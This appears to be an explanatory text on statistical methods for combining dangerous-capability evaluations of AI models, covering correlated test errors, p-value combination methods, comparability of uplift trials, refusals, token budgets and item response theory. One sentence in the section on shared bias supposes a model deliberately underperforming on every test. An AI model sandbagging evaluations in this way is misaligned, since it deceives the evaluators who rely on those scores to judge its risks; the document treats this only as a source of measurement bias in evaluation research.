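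A shared setup can make test results dependent even when the tests have no questions or people in common. For instance, if two evaluators use the same agent software, a fault that sometimes ends long sessions early could affect both sets of results. The Global Flourishing Study surveyed different people in each country, but *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses for wave 1* still says it is unsafe to assume independence, because the countries share survey items, translation procedures and data-cleaning methods.

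### Correlated random error and shared bias

The error in each test can be written as a sum of three parts:

error = *b* + *u* + *e*

Here *b* is a bias that would recur on every repeat, *u* is luck that all the tests share, and *e* is luck specific to one test. Averaging *k* tests divides the variance of *e* by *k* but leaves *b* and *u* unchanged. If the analyst wrongly assumes independence, the shared luck *u* makes the interval too narrow, which a larger standard error can fix. The bias *b* puts the interval in the wrong place, and correcting the variance does not fix that.

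A fault that affects all the tests can be shared luck or a bias, depending on whether it would recur if the tests were repeated. If a server problem slows the model on the one day when an evaluator runs all the tests, the effect is shared luck, because another day would probably go better. If the software always cuts off long answers, the effect is a bias. A grader's leniency is also a bias if the same grader would mark the repeated tests.

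Weak elicitation is a particularly important source of bias. Suppose better prompts and tools would have raised the probit difference by 0.3 in each of the three invented uplift trials. The pooled estimate should then have been 0.74 instead of 0.44. With 25 times as many trials and the same weak elicitation, the 95% interval would shrink to about 0.37 to 0.51 and exclude the correct value of 0.74. A model that deliberately underperformed on every test would cause the same kind of bias.

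To estimate a bias, evaluators have to vary its cause. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a framework from the AI Security Institute, shows how a statistical model of test results can include a term for the testing conditions. That term can measure the effect of better elicitation only if the evaluator has run the tests both with and without it.

### Correcting *Z* for correlation

When there is no real effect, each z-statistic has variance 1, so the covariance of two of them is simply their correlation. For tests *i* and *j*, write it as ρ*ᵢⱼ*. The variance of the weighted sum is then:

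Var(Σ*wz*) = Σ*w*² + 2Σ*wᵢwⱼ*ρ*ᵢⱼ*

The second sum covers each pair of tests once. With *k* tests, equal weights of 1 and the same correlation ρ for every pair, there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, and each adds 2ρ. The variance is therefore

*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)ρ = *k*(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Stouffer's method already divides the sum by √*k*, so the analyst has to divide *Z* by a further √(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). For the three invented trials, this gives:

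| Correlation ρ | Divisor | Corrected *Z* (invented data) | One-sided p | False alarm rate of a 5% test without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.61 | 0.0045 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 2.38 | 0.0086 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 1.26 | 2.06 | 0.020 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.85 | 0.032 | 12% |
| 1 | 1.73 | 1.51 | 0.066 | 17% |

When the correlation ρ is 1, the corrected *Z* is the average of the three z-statistics, because the trials amount to one trial reported three times. The combined result stays significant at the 5% level until ρ reaches 0.76 on a one-sided test, or 0.39 on a two-sided test.

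False alarms become more common as the number of tests grows. With ten tests and a correlation of 0.3, the uncorrected method gives a false alarm about 20% of the time. Simulations in *Stable combination tests* (2021) also show Stouffer's method rejecting the null hypothesis too often as the dependence gets stronger.

The loss can also be expressed as the effective number of tests, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). At ρ = 0.3, three tests are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and even an unlimited number are equivalent to only 1/ρ, or 3.3. Hossain and colleagues use this formula for graders. Their main group of ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three frontier judges were equivalent to only 1.4. Adding judges with different errors can increase the effective number. Six frontier judges counted as 1.9, and adding five weaker open-weight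 models raised the total to 3.8. But more independent errors do not guarantee better decisions. That mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone.

An analyst pooling effect sizes needs to make the same correction. In the invented trials, the interval for the pooled probit difference widens from [0.11, 0.77] to [0.02, 0.86] at ρ = 0.3, and to [−0.03, 0.91] at ρ = 0.5. For the five tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial, assuming a correlation of 0.3 would widen the interval from [−0.02, 0.40] to [−0.12, 0.50].

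Correlation does not always make a result less certain. If participants divide a fixed amount of time between two tasks, success on one may come at the expense of the other. The correlation is then negative, and the uncorrected *Z* is too cautious. Dependence also helps within a single comparison. When two AI models answer the same questions, hard questions lower both scores and largely cancel out of the difference. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' scores on individual questions. At 0.5, comparing the models question by question halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but the formula there gives a half.)

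### Clustered standard errors

If related questions come in identifiable groups, the analyst can measure their dependence directly with a clustered standard error. Its square is the ordinary squared standard error plus a term for every pair of questions in the same group: twice the product of the two scores' deviations from the mean score, divided by *n*². If the model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Otherwise they roughly cancel and the standard error changes little.

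Miller calculated both clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large, so the size of the correction is hard to guess in advance.

Clustering assumes that there are many independent groups. The economists Cameron and Miller (2022) warn in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that the intervals are too narrow when there are few groups. Qiu found the same with a related method that resamples whole groups. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time for maths problems from ten templates, and 53% of the time for coding tasks from two software projects. They never contained it when the tasks came from only one project, because a single group gives no information about how groups differ.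 Clustering therefore works for related questions within a test, but not for estimating the correlation among four danger tests that share one setup.

Qiu estimates the correlation from earlier results and widens the new intervals accordingly. This correction brought coverage on the concentrated sets to between 93% and 98%. It failed when the score was the chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, where coverage with ten templates was only 76%. An evaluator who counts any success in several attempts would need to check the correction separately for that score.

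### Known, estimated and bounded correlations

Sometimes the design of the tests determines the correlation between their results, as when they share a comparison group. The analyst can then put each pair's correlation into the variance formula. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* (Cinar and Viechtbauer, 2022) calls this version of Stouffer's method "Strube's method". Strube's method assumes that the z-statistics are jointly normal and that the correlations are correct.

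If the correlation is unknown, Hartung's method estimates it from the z-statistics. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) uses this method to combine tests that detect unusual inputs to AI systems. The estimate is one minus the sample variance of the z-statistics, which should average 1 for independent tests and less for correlated ones. For the invented trials, the estimate is 0.90, which would reduce *Z* to 1.56. But three independent tests of equal strength would give an estimate above 0.5 about 39% of the time, so the method needs many more tests than a danger assessment usually has.

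A safer option is to use an upper limit on the variance. With positive weights, the variance of a weighted sum can't exceed (Σ*w*)², so dividing by Σ*w* instead of √Σ*w*² covers every possible correlation. *Smoothed Nested Testing on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2019) proves that a conservative version of Stouffer's method remains valid with unknown correlations if the z-statistics are jointly normal. For the invented data, this gives a *Z* of 1.51, shown in the last row of the table above. An analyst who can defend a tighter limit, such as a correlation of at most 0.5 for every pair, can use 1.85 instead.

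### Combining dependent p-values

Brown's method extends Fisher's method to correlated tests. When there is no real effect, Fisher's statistic still averages 2*k*, but positive correlation raises its variance above the usual 4*k*. Brown's method therefore compares the statistic with a stretched chi-squared distribution, *c* times a chi-squared quantity with *f* degrees of freedom. It matches the mean and the variance by setting

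*c* = variance / (2 × mean)

*f* = 2 × mean² / variance

For the invented trials at ρ = 0.3, the variance rises from 12 to about 18.3. That gives *c* = 1.52 and *f* = 3.9, and the p-value rises from 0.011 to 0.027.

Cinar and Viechtbauer compared these methods in simulations based on 30,910 human genes, where nearby genetic variants are correlated. At the 5% level, the uncorrected Fisher and Stouffer methods gave too many false alarms. Strube's method averaged slightly above 5%, while Brown's averaged about 5% and varied least from gene to gene. Brown's original method is for one-sided p-values, and it did worse when applied to two-sided ones without adjustment. Geneticists can look up how variants correlate in a reference population, but dangerous-capability testers have no such reference, so the accuracy of Brown's method depends on their guess at ρ.

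The harmonic mean p-value, which is the number of tests divided by the sum of 1/p, doesn't require a value for ρ. Wilson (2019), in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests*, recommends it when p-values may be positively correlated. It has to be somewhat below 0.05 to be significant at the 5% level. With ten tests, the cutoff is 0.040. The derivation of these cutoffs formally assumes independence, as Wilson acknowledges in *Generalized mean p-values for combining dependent tests* (2020), though they are fairly robust to dependence. Vovk and Wang have worked out cutoffs for worst-case dependence.

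A harmonic mean can't be smaller than the smallest number in it. For the invented trials it is 0.057, which is weaker evidence than Trial A's p-value of 0.037. The harmonic mean is therefore useful for finding a strong signal among many tests, but not for combining several modest results into stronger evidence.

The crudest option is the Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (Bogomolov, 2021) lists it among the methods valid under any form of dependence.

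| Method | Assumption about dependence | Combined one-sided p (invented data) |
|---|---|---|
| Stouffer | None between tests | 0.0045 |
| Stouffer, corrected | ρ = 0.3 for every pair | 0.020 |
| Brown | ρ = 0.3 for every pair | 0.027 |
| Harmonic mean | Unknown positive dependence | 0.057, before a small upward adjustment |
| Stouffer, worst case | Any correlation, jointly normal | 0.066 |
| Bonferroni | Any dependence | 0.11 |

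No method that works without a value for ρ reaches the 5% level here. Evaluators can avoid much of this loss by publishing results for each question and participant, so that others can estimate the correlations.

### Multilevel models

With such detailed results, an analyst can model the dependence instead of correcting for it afterwards. A multilevel model, the kind Hong and colleagues fitted to their five tasks, can group answers by question, questions by subject area, and areas by broader domain, and estimate how much scores vary at each level. Luettgau and colleagues recommend Bayesian versions for tests with fewer than 20 data points, where standard methods are unreliable.

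These models assume that the analyst has included the important sources of dependence and chosen reasonable distributions for them. If two tests share a grader and the model has no term for graders, its intervals will still be too narrow. Adding the term doesn't help much when there are only two or three graders, because the data contain little information about how graders differ.

The uncertainty also depends on whether the estimate is meant to cover only the kinds of attack tested or new kinds as well. Llewellyn and colleagues group prompts by similarity of meaning, assume a common success rate within each group and weight the groups equally. On one set of attacks, this lowered the estimated success rate against a small language model from 31% to 26% and narrowed the 95% interval from 22–40% to 24–28%, even though the method counts fewer independent prompts. The interval probably narrowed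 because the model averages over the groups in the test and doesn't allow for the different groups that another test might contain. An interval this narrow would be misleading if applied to new kinds of attack.

### Merging dependent tests before pooling

The simplest remedy is to combine dependent results into one result and pool that with the independent ones. If two organisations run the same question set, the analyst can average their scores on each question and calculate the standard error across questions. In Miller's example with 100 questions and one run by each organisation, the standard error is 4.1 percentage points. Treating the two runs as independent would give 3.5. If the same people attempt several tasks, the analyst can give each person one score, such as the share of tasks completed, and compare the groups on that. Neither calculation needs a value for ρ, because the variation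 between questions or people already reflects it.

Without the original data, the analyst has to combine the z-statistics using an assumed correlation. Suppose the invented Trials A and C have a correlation of 0.5 and Trial B is independent of both. Merging A and C gives a *z* of 1.94, and pooling that with B gives a *Z* of 2.19. Applying the full variance formula to all three trials with equal weights gives 2.26. The results differ because merging A and C first gives Trial B more weight.

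Merging assumes that the merged groups are independent of each other, and it hides any differences between the tests inside a group. It still seems the best default for dangerous-capability tests, because there are usually too few of them to estimate correlations and it's often obvious which ones share questions, participants or graders. The analyst should decide on the groups before seeing the scores. If nobody can supply the original data or defend a value for ρ, the analyst can choose one test from each group in advance and pool only those.

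## What tests must share before they can be pooled

Two test results can be independent, correctly calculated and on the same probit scale, and still measure different things. A standard error describes how far a result may lie from the quantity its test is meant to measure. It doesn't show whether another test is meant to measure the same quantity, so the analyst has to check that separately.

A complete target quantity includes the conditions of the test. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyberattack tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. AISI specifies that this estimate applies to its test setup, to tasks like those in its set, and to a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). If another evaluator allowed ten times as many tokens,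 its result would have a different target, even in the same unit.

The same answers can also be used to estimate either a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions or its accuracy on all similar questions. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider set. If one evaluator reports an interval for the fixed questions and another reports one for all similar questions, inverse-variance weighting will give the first evaluator too much weight, because its interval leaves out the uncertainty from sampling the questions.

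### Discrimination

A test's difficulty drops out of a probit difference, but its discrimination, which is how steeply the success rate rises with ability, does not. Write θ for ability, *b* for difficulty and *a* for discrimination:

*P* = Φ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Taking the probit of both sides gives probit(*P*) = *a*(θ − *b*). If AI help raises ability from θ₁ to θ₂, the probit difference is *a*(θ₂ − θ₁), so it depends on the test as well as the gain. Suppose ability rises by 0.5, from 0.25 below the difficulty to 0.25 above it:

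| Discrimination | Success rate before | Success rate after | Probit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1 | 40% | 60% | 0.5 |
| *a* = 2 | 31% | 69% | 1.0 |

A test's discrimination, *a*, is low when luck matters a lot. In the hidden-quantity picture, a person's attempts vary around their ability with a standard deviation of 1/*a*. A probit difference is in units of that standard deviation, which can be larger for a laboratory task that one slip can ruin than for a carefully written exam.

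Mixing easy and hard questions also flattens the curve. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the set behaves like a single test with discrimination *a*/√(1 + *a*²σ²). With *a* = 2 and σ = 1, this discrimination is 0.89, so a gain of 0.5 in ability produces a probit difference of 0.45 instead of 1.0. A group of participants with very mixed abilities has the same effect.

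An analyst who pools the two tests in the table with equal weights gets 0.75, which is wrong for both. A random-effects model would treat the gap between the two results as between-test variance, even though AI help raised ability equally. An analyst who knows *a* can fix this by dividing each test's probit difference and standard error by that test's *a*, which makes both estimates 0.5. If both standard errors were originally 0.2, the second test's falls to 0.1, and that test, which is more discriminating, gets four times the weight.

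The division leaves each z-statistic unchanged, so discrimination affects the power of Stouffer's method but not its false alarm rate. Discrimination matters a great deal for an effect size, but a single uplift trial can't measure it, because the trial estimates only the product of *a* and the gain. A large gain on an undiscriminating test can produce the same estimate as a small gain on a discriminating one.

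### Comparators and populations

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on mid-2025 interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, and six were about biology. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews may miss problems specific to developers' own trials.

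Interviewees described several problems that make trials hard to compare. Researchers have to narrow a misuse scenario to a few pathways before they can study it, and one interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule it out on the others. Also, some comparison groups had basic internet search, while others had human experts or other software.

When trials compare AI with different baselines, an analyst can sometimes convert between the baselines using a trial that compares them with each other. Suppose AI beats no help by 0.8 probit units in one trial, and the internet beats no help by 0.3 in another, each with a standard error of 0.25. If the people and tasks are similar, AI beats the internet by about 0.5. But the variances add, so the standard error of the difference is 0.35 and the 95% interval includes zero.

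People in a trial's comparison group may not follow the protocol. One interviewee expected more cheating than in drug trials, because people in an internet-only group can easily open a chatbot. If AI raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, and a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses it, that group's rate becomes 45% and the probit difference falls from 0.51 to 0.38. Two trials with the same written protocol but different supervision could therefore produce results that differ by 0.13.

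Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and skills differ. Participants' experience with AI also affects how much uplift a trial measures. One interviewee expected little uplift among people who had never used AI, and more among the same people after six months of learning. Repeating a trial a year later with the same model and equally inexperienced biologists may give a larger effect, because the new participants may have used AI more.

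Published reports often leave out the details needed to check whether tests are similar enough to pool. An interviewee complained that readers of developers' reports often can't tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a project. Without these details, the analyst doesn't know the target quantity and has no basis for adjusting the results.

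Human baselines have similar gaps. The experts who took SecureBio's question sets often answered only some of the questions. On one set, SecureBio ranked a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at the 100th percentile of experts, although one expert who answered just two questions scored higher.

### Model versions and test versions

Even one developer's tests of one named model can involve different versions. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic took several scores on known weapons from an earlier version without the usual safeguards, because refusals tended to lower the results. Anthropic used the final version for the automated tests on new weapons. However, a summary earlier in the same document lists the final version for every test. Pooling the two sets of scores would produce an ability estimate that describes neither version.

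Commercial models can also change without notice. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees saw the "same exact model" start refusing more requests while the team was designing a study. If the change reaches everyone in a trial at the same time, the comparison between groups may still be fair, but the result applies to a product that changed during the trial.

Tests also change over time. Anthropic updated its setup for the virology question set and ran two older models on both versions. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. On the probit scale, Mythos 5 moved from 0.08 behind Opus 5 to 0.10 ahead. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and they may well be chance. But an analyst who compared one model's old score with the other's new score would find a raw gap of zero or 0.01 and miss the reversal.

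*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues that evaluators have to link the versions of a benchmark on a common scale before they treat the scores as one series. The usual first step is to run the same models on both versions. Anthropic did this with two models, which are too few to estimate a link well.

### Refusals

SecureBio's April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5 shows how refusals can determine the result of a comparison. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filter for the test, and the later of two pre-release versions refused almost none of the questions. Some comparison models refused 35% to 90% of a question set, or more.

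| Question set | GPT-5.5 score | GPT-5.5 refusals | Models that did better on the questions they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 64.7% | 0.1% | Claude Opus 4 (refused over 90%), GPT-5.4 (refused 35%) |
| Molecular biology | 56.2% | None | Claude Opus 4 (refused over half) |
| Rare expert knowledge | 53.2% | 4.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 (each refused about 16%) |

Suppose a model refuses 35% of a test's questions and gets 60% of the rest right. Counting refusals as wrong gives a score of 39%, and leaving them out gives 60%, a difference of 0.53 probit units. If the model could have answered every refused question correctly, its score would be 74%. If it refused 90% of the questions and still got 60% of the rest right, the possible range would run from 6% to 96%, so the test would provide almost no information about ability.

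An evaluator who leaves refusals out assumes that the refused questions are no harder than the others, which is doubtful if models refuse the most specialised ones. Counting refusals as wrong answers is reasonable if the target is what an ordinary user can get from the released model. If the target is what someone could get after removing the safeguards, the evaluator needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or at least bounds on that version's score.

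Refusals can also be partial. On some agent tasks, GPT-5.5 declined and then supplied much of the answer. Its raw accuracy on several tasks was higher than the share of runs without a refusal, so discarding every run with a refusal would have hidden some of the model's ability.

### Tools and computing budget

AISI's 2026 study of computing budgets measured how far a token limit can hold down a score. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. Each model made ten runs at every task and could submit answers repeatedly, with feedback on whether they were correct in half of the runs. The average gains over the usual budgets were:

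| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

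The software gains are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those two benchmarks by about 25%. Models solved about 8% of AISI's own cyber tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens. With a smaller budget, every model would have failed, whatever its ability.

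AISI also estimated the length of cyber task, measured in expert working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, and the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The right correction for a low-budget result depends on both the model and the test, so an analyst can't add a constant.

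A correction from cyber tests might not work in biology either. AISI found that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and a model usually can't check laboratory advice that way. Testers may also measure budgets in different units. In an earlier study, AISI used tokens while its partner Irregular used turns.

The software around a model matters too. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) predicted agents' full-benchmark scores from a selection of tasks. The predicted rankings stayed close to the true ones throughout, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. But when the surrounding software changed, the share of variation in scores that the predictions explained fell from 90% to 65%. Pooling uses the scores, so it doesn't benefit from the stable rankings.

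The outside reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 estimated, by comparing costs, that people on the RNA task had two to ten times the model's resources. People were told to spend no more than two to three hours, while the model had a graphics processor and one million tokens. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at about $150 to $250 an hour. Wages alone would be $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times the price of the tokens, so the estimate presumably allows for other costs. The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the model's budget, show how the score changes with it, or justify the current level.

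Equal spending may not be the right standard either, because Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a rare specialist. Such a team could spend far more than $50, so the most relevant score is the one the model reaches on the team's budget.

### Scoring rules and direction

*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) gives two examples of how scoring changes a result. On one agent benchmark, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points over single attempts. On another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when human experts did the grading, but GPT-4o ranked first when an AI did.

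The number of attempts can have an even larger effect on the probit scale. If a model has an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, it will succeed at least once in four attempts 94% of the time, which raises its probit from 0 to 1.53 with no change in ability. Feedback between attempts also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that resubmitting added 25.2 points when models learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when they didn't. Which figure is more relevant depends on whether an attacker can recognise success.

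A score where lower is better needs its sign reversed before pooling, but some scores don't belong in the pool with either sign. For example, SecureBio's assessment includes a test of whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A low refusal rate makes a model more dangerous to release, but it isn't evidence that the model knows more biology.

### How alike must the studies be?

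Few dangerous-capability tests will match on all these points, and researchers disagree about how much tests can differ and still be pooled. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that testing a model in a shared setup measures something different from testing a complete agent tuned by its developer, and that the two kinds of score should not go into a single ranking. Applied to meta-analysis, this reasoning would allow only close replications to be pooled. The average would then have a clear meaning, and no statistical model would have to account for differences that the analyst could have seen in advance.

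Brini and Leung (2026), in *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, argue that studies need not be closely similar to be pooled, because no two studies match perfectly and random-effects models exist to combine diverse ones. Their example is a review of remote care that pools studies of diabetes and chronic lung disease, because it makes sense to ask whether remote care helps people with chronic illness in general. The analyst can then examine whether the effect differs by disease.

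Two trials with the same protocol are an easy case. Suppose a second laboratory repeats the invented Trial A with the same task, model version and kind of participant, and 22 of 40 people succeed with AI against 17 of 40 without it. The replication's probit difference is 0.31, and pooling it with Trial A's 0.51 gives 0.41, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.80. The strict side would accept pooling these trials, as would Brini and Leung, who allow a common-effect model when several sites share a protocol, a source of participants and outcomes.

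A question set and a laboratory trial are much harder to combine. Claude Sonnet 5 leads experts by 0.64 probit units on the virology questions, and the pooled effect in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial is 0.19. The first figure compares a model with experts, while the second compares novices who have AI with novices who don't, so it is hard to say what their average would measure.

A fairer test of the broad view compares studies with the same comparator and similar participants. In the study of computer-based tasks, AI improved novices' answers to virology questions by 1.04 probit units over the internet alone. In the laboratory study, it improved novices' success in producing a harmless virus by 0.27. Whether AI helps novices with virology is a sensible question, and a random-effects model would give an average effect of perhaps 0.65.

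That average depends on which studies people happened to run. Suppose the true effect is 1.0 on written questions and 0.2 in the laboratory. Ten written studies and two laboratory trials would average about 0.87, while two written studies and ten laboratory trials would average 0.33. Written tests are cheaper, so they will usually dominate the average. Huang's approach avoids this by fixing the weight of each kind of task in advance, according to the target, and it gives no overall figure if one kind has no data. Equal weights give 0.6 in both cases, but whoever chooses them must still justify that choice.

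Brini and Leung would handle the difference with a subgroup analysis or a meta-regression, which estimates how the effect changes with features of the studies. They suggest at least ten studies for each feature. Danger assessments seldom have that many, and a subgroup analysis with one study in each group amounts to reporting the two results separately, so in practice the two sides would often do the same thing with danger tests. Random-effects pooling is easiest to defend when the tests differ but nobody could have predicted which would show the larger effect. Most people could have predicted this for a written exam and eight weeks of laboratory work, so pooling those two is harder to defend.

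Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy on convergent evidence from studies with complementary designs. This is a good reason to run both kinds of study, but not to average their results, because readers need to see the results separately to judge whether they converge.

### Pool, adjust or report separately

The analyst should make these checks before seeing the scores. A single match in the last column is reason enough not to pool two results.

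| Check | Pool | Adjust first | Report separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Same task, or similar tasks with no reason to expect a larger effect on one | Discrimination differs but is known | Written knowledge and practical work |
| Comparator | Same | Another study links the two | Experts in one test, people without AI in the other |
| Population | Similar skills and experience with AI | Individual results allow reweighting | Novices and specialists |
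| Model version | Same | Shared tests link the versions | Version unknown |
| Refusals | Few, and counted the same way | Recount them the same way and give bounds | Most answers missing |
| Tools and budget | Same | Scores available at a matching budget | Budget unknown |
| Scoring rule | Same | Individual attempts allow rescoring | Only totals under different rules |
| Direction | Higher means more capable | Reverse the sign | Score doesn't measure capability |

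## Models that estimate ability and test difficulty together

The main alternative to probit pooling is to fit one statistical model to the scores of many AI models on many tests. The fit estimates an ability for every AI model together with a difficulty and a discrimination for every test. Researchers already use this approach to track AI progress, and SecureBio uses it for biology tests, so it is more established in practice than probit pooling.

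### Item response theory

The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Item response theory gives the probability that a test-taker answers an item, usually a single question, correctly. The two-parameter version is

*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

Here θ is ability, *b* is difficulty and *a* is discrimination, as in the normal-curve formula of the previous section. Using the logistic curve instead of the normal one makes *a* about 1.7 times as large and changes little else. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success.

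The analyst knows none of these values beforehand and looks for the set that makes the observed right and wrong answers most probable. A question that most AI models get wrong gets a high difficulty estimate. A question gets a high discrimination estimate if the AI models that pass it also do well on the other questions and the ones that fail it do badly. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula to 5,067 questions from eight safety benchmarks and found that discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark.

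When questions differ in discrimination, each correct answer counts toward the ability estimate in proportion to its question's discrimination. Two AI models with the same accuracy can therefore get different ability estimates, as *Position* (2025) points out. If all questions discriminated equally, the estimate would depend only on the number of correct answers.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every discrimination. The analyst has to choose two reference points, and all other values are relative to those.

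### How shared AI models link different tests

Two AI models can get comparable abilities without ever taking the same test, provided that other AI models connect them. In this invented example, both tests have a normal-curve discrimination of 1:

| Invented AI model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | Not taken |
| Y | 84% | 31% |
| Z | Not taken | 69% |

If the easy test's difficulty is set to 0, X's ability is probit(0.50), or 0, and Y's is probit(0.84), or about 1. Y's probit on the hard test is −0.5, so that test's difficulty must be 1.5. Z's probit on the hard test is 0.5, so its ability is 2, two units above X's. Without Y, which took both tests, the results would be consistent with any gap between X and Z.

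Through the link, an error in one model's score also affects the estimates for other models. Suppose Y refused half of the hard questions it would otherwise have got right. Its score would fall to about 15%, the hard test's estimated difficulty would rise by half a unit, and Z's estimated ability would rise to about 2.5, even though Z's answers had not changed.

Y alone can link the tests only because the example assumes their discriminations are known. If the hard test's discrimination is unknown, the analyst needs at least one more shared AI model with a different ability, and a precise link needs many more. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* compared seven AI models' results on two versions of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes half of the time. On a logarithmic scale, gaps between AI models were about 1.21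 times as large on the new version as on the old one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. With only seven AI models, such a comparison can reliably detect a departure from equal gaps only if it is about 25% or larger. Detecting a 10% departure would take roughly 23 to 31 shared AI models.

The choice of curve also affects the link. For six AI models that took both the knowledge benchmark MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the same calculation gave 1.31 on raw scores, 0.98 on logits and 1.04 on probits. On the last two scales, the newer test looks like the older one with a higher difficulty, which is much easier to handle. Six AI models are too few to establish this firmly, and MMLU-Pro also changed the kind of question.

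A link between two tests fails if the shared test-taker isn't the same on both. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains that in agent tasks the test-taker is the AI model together with the software that runs it. If an evaluator changes that software between the two tests, they have tested two different systems under the same name.

Most AI tests also have far fewer test-takers than human exams. If a question perfectly divides a small group of AI models into strong and weak, its best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how serious this problem was by fitting each half of their AI models separately. On one benchmark, the 25 most discriminating questions in the first half retained only 28% of their discrimination in the second. Adding priors that pull extreme values towards the middle raised this to 68%. Jiang, Kwon and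 colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 combinations of data and methods. They found that classical fitting methods can become unworkable on large benchmarks, and that faster methods can give unreliable rankings when there are few AI models or their abilities form clusters.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known use of this approach in AI treats a whole benchmark as one item. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They assumed that

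expected score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is an AI model's capability, *D* is a benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, another name for discrimination. They then chose the values that minimised the squared gaps between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. To fix the scale, they gave an old language benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

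On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values explained 81% of the variation on average. Several Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models did the opposite, which suggests that their developers had different priorities.

When an analysis uses whole-benchmark averages, splitting a benchmark into two halves and listing them separately gives its questions twice the influence without adding any evidence. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using question-level results where they exist.

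Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the paper, publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now uses 41 benchmarks. Its *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit that gives each AI model an average and a 90% interval. The index includes an AI model only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because scores near the limits give little information about its position on the scale. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two have no uncertainty, and every other interval describes a position relative to them.

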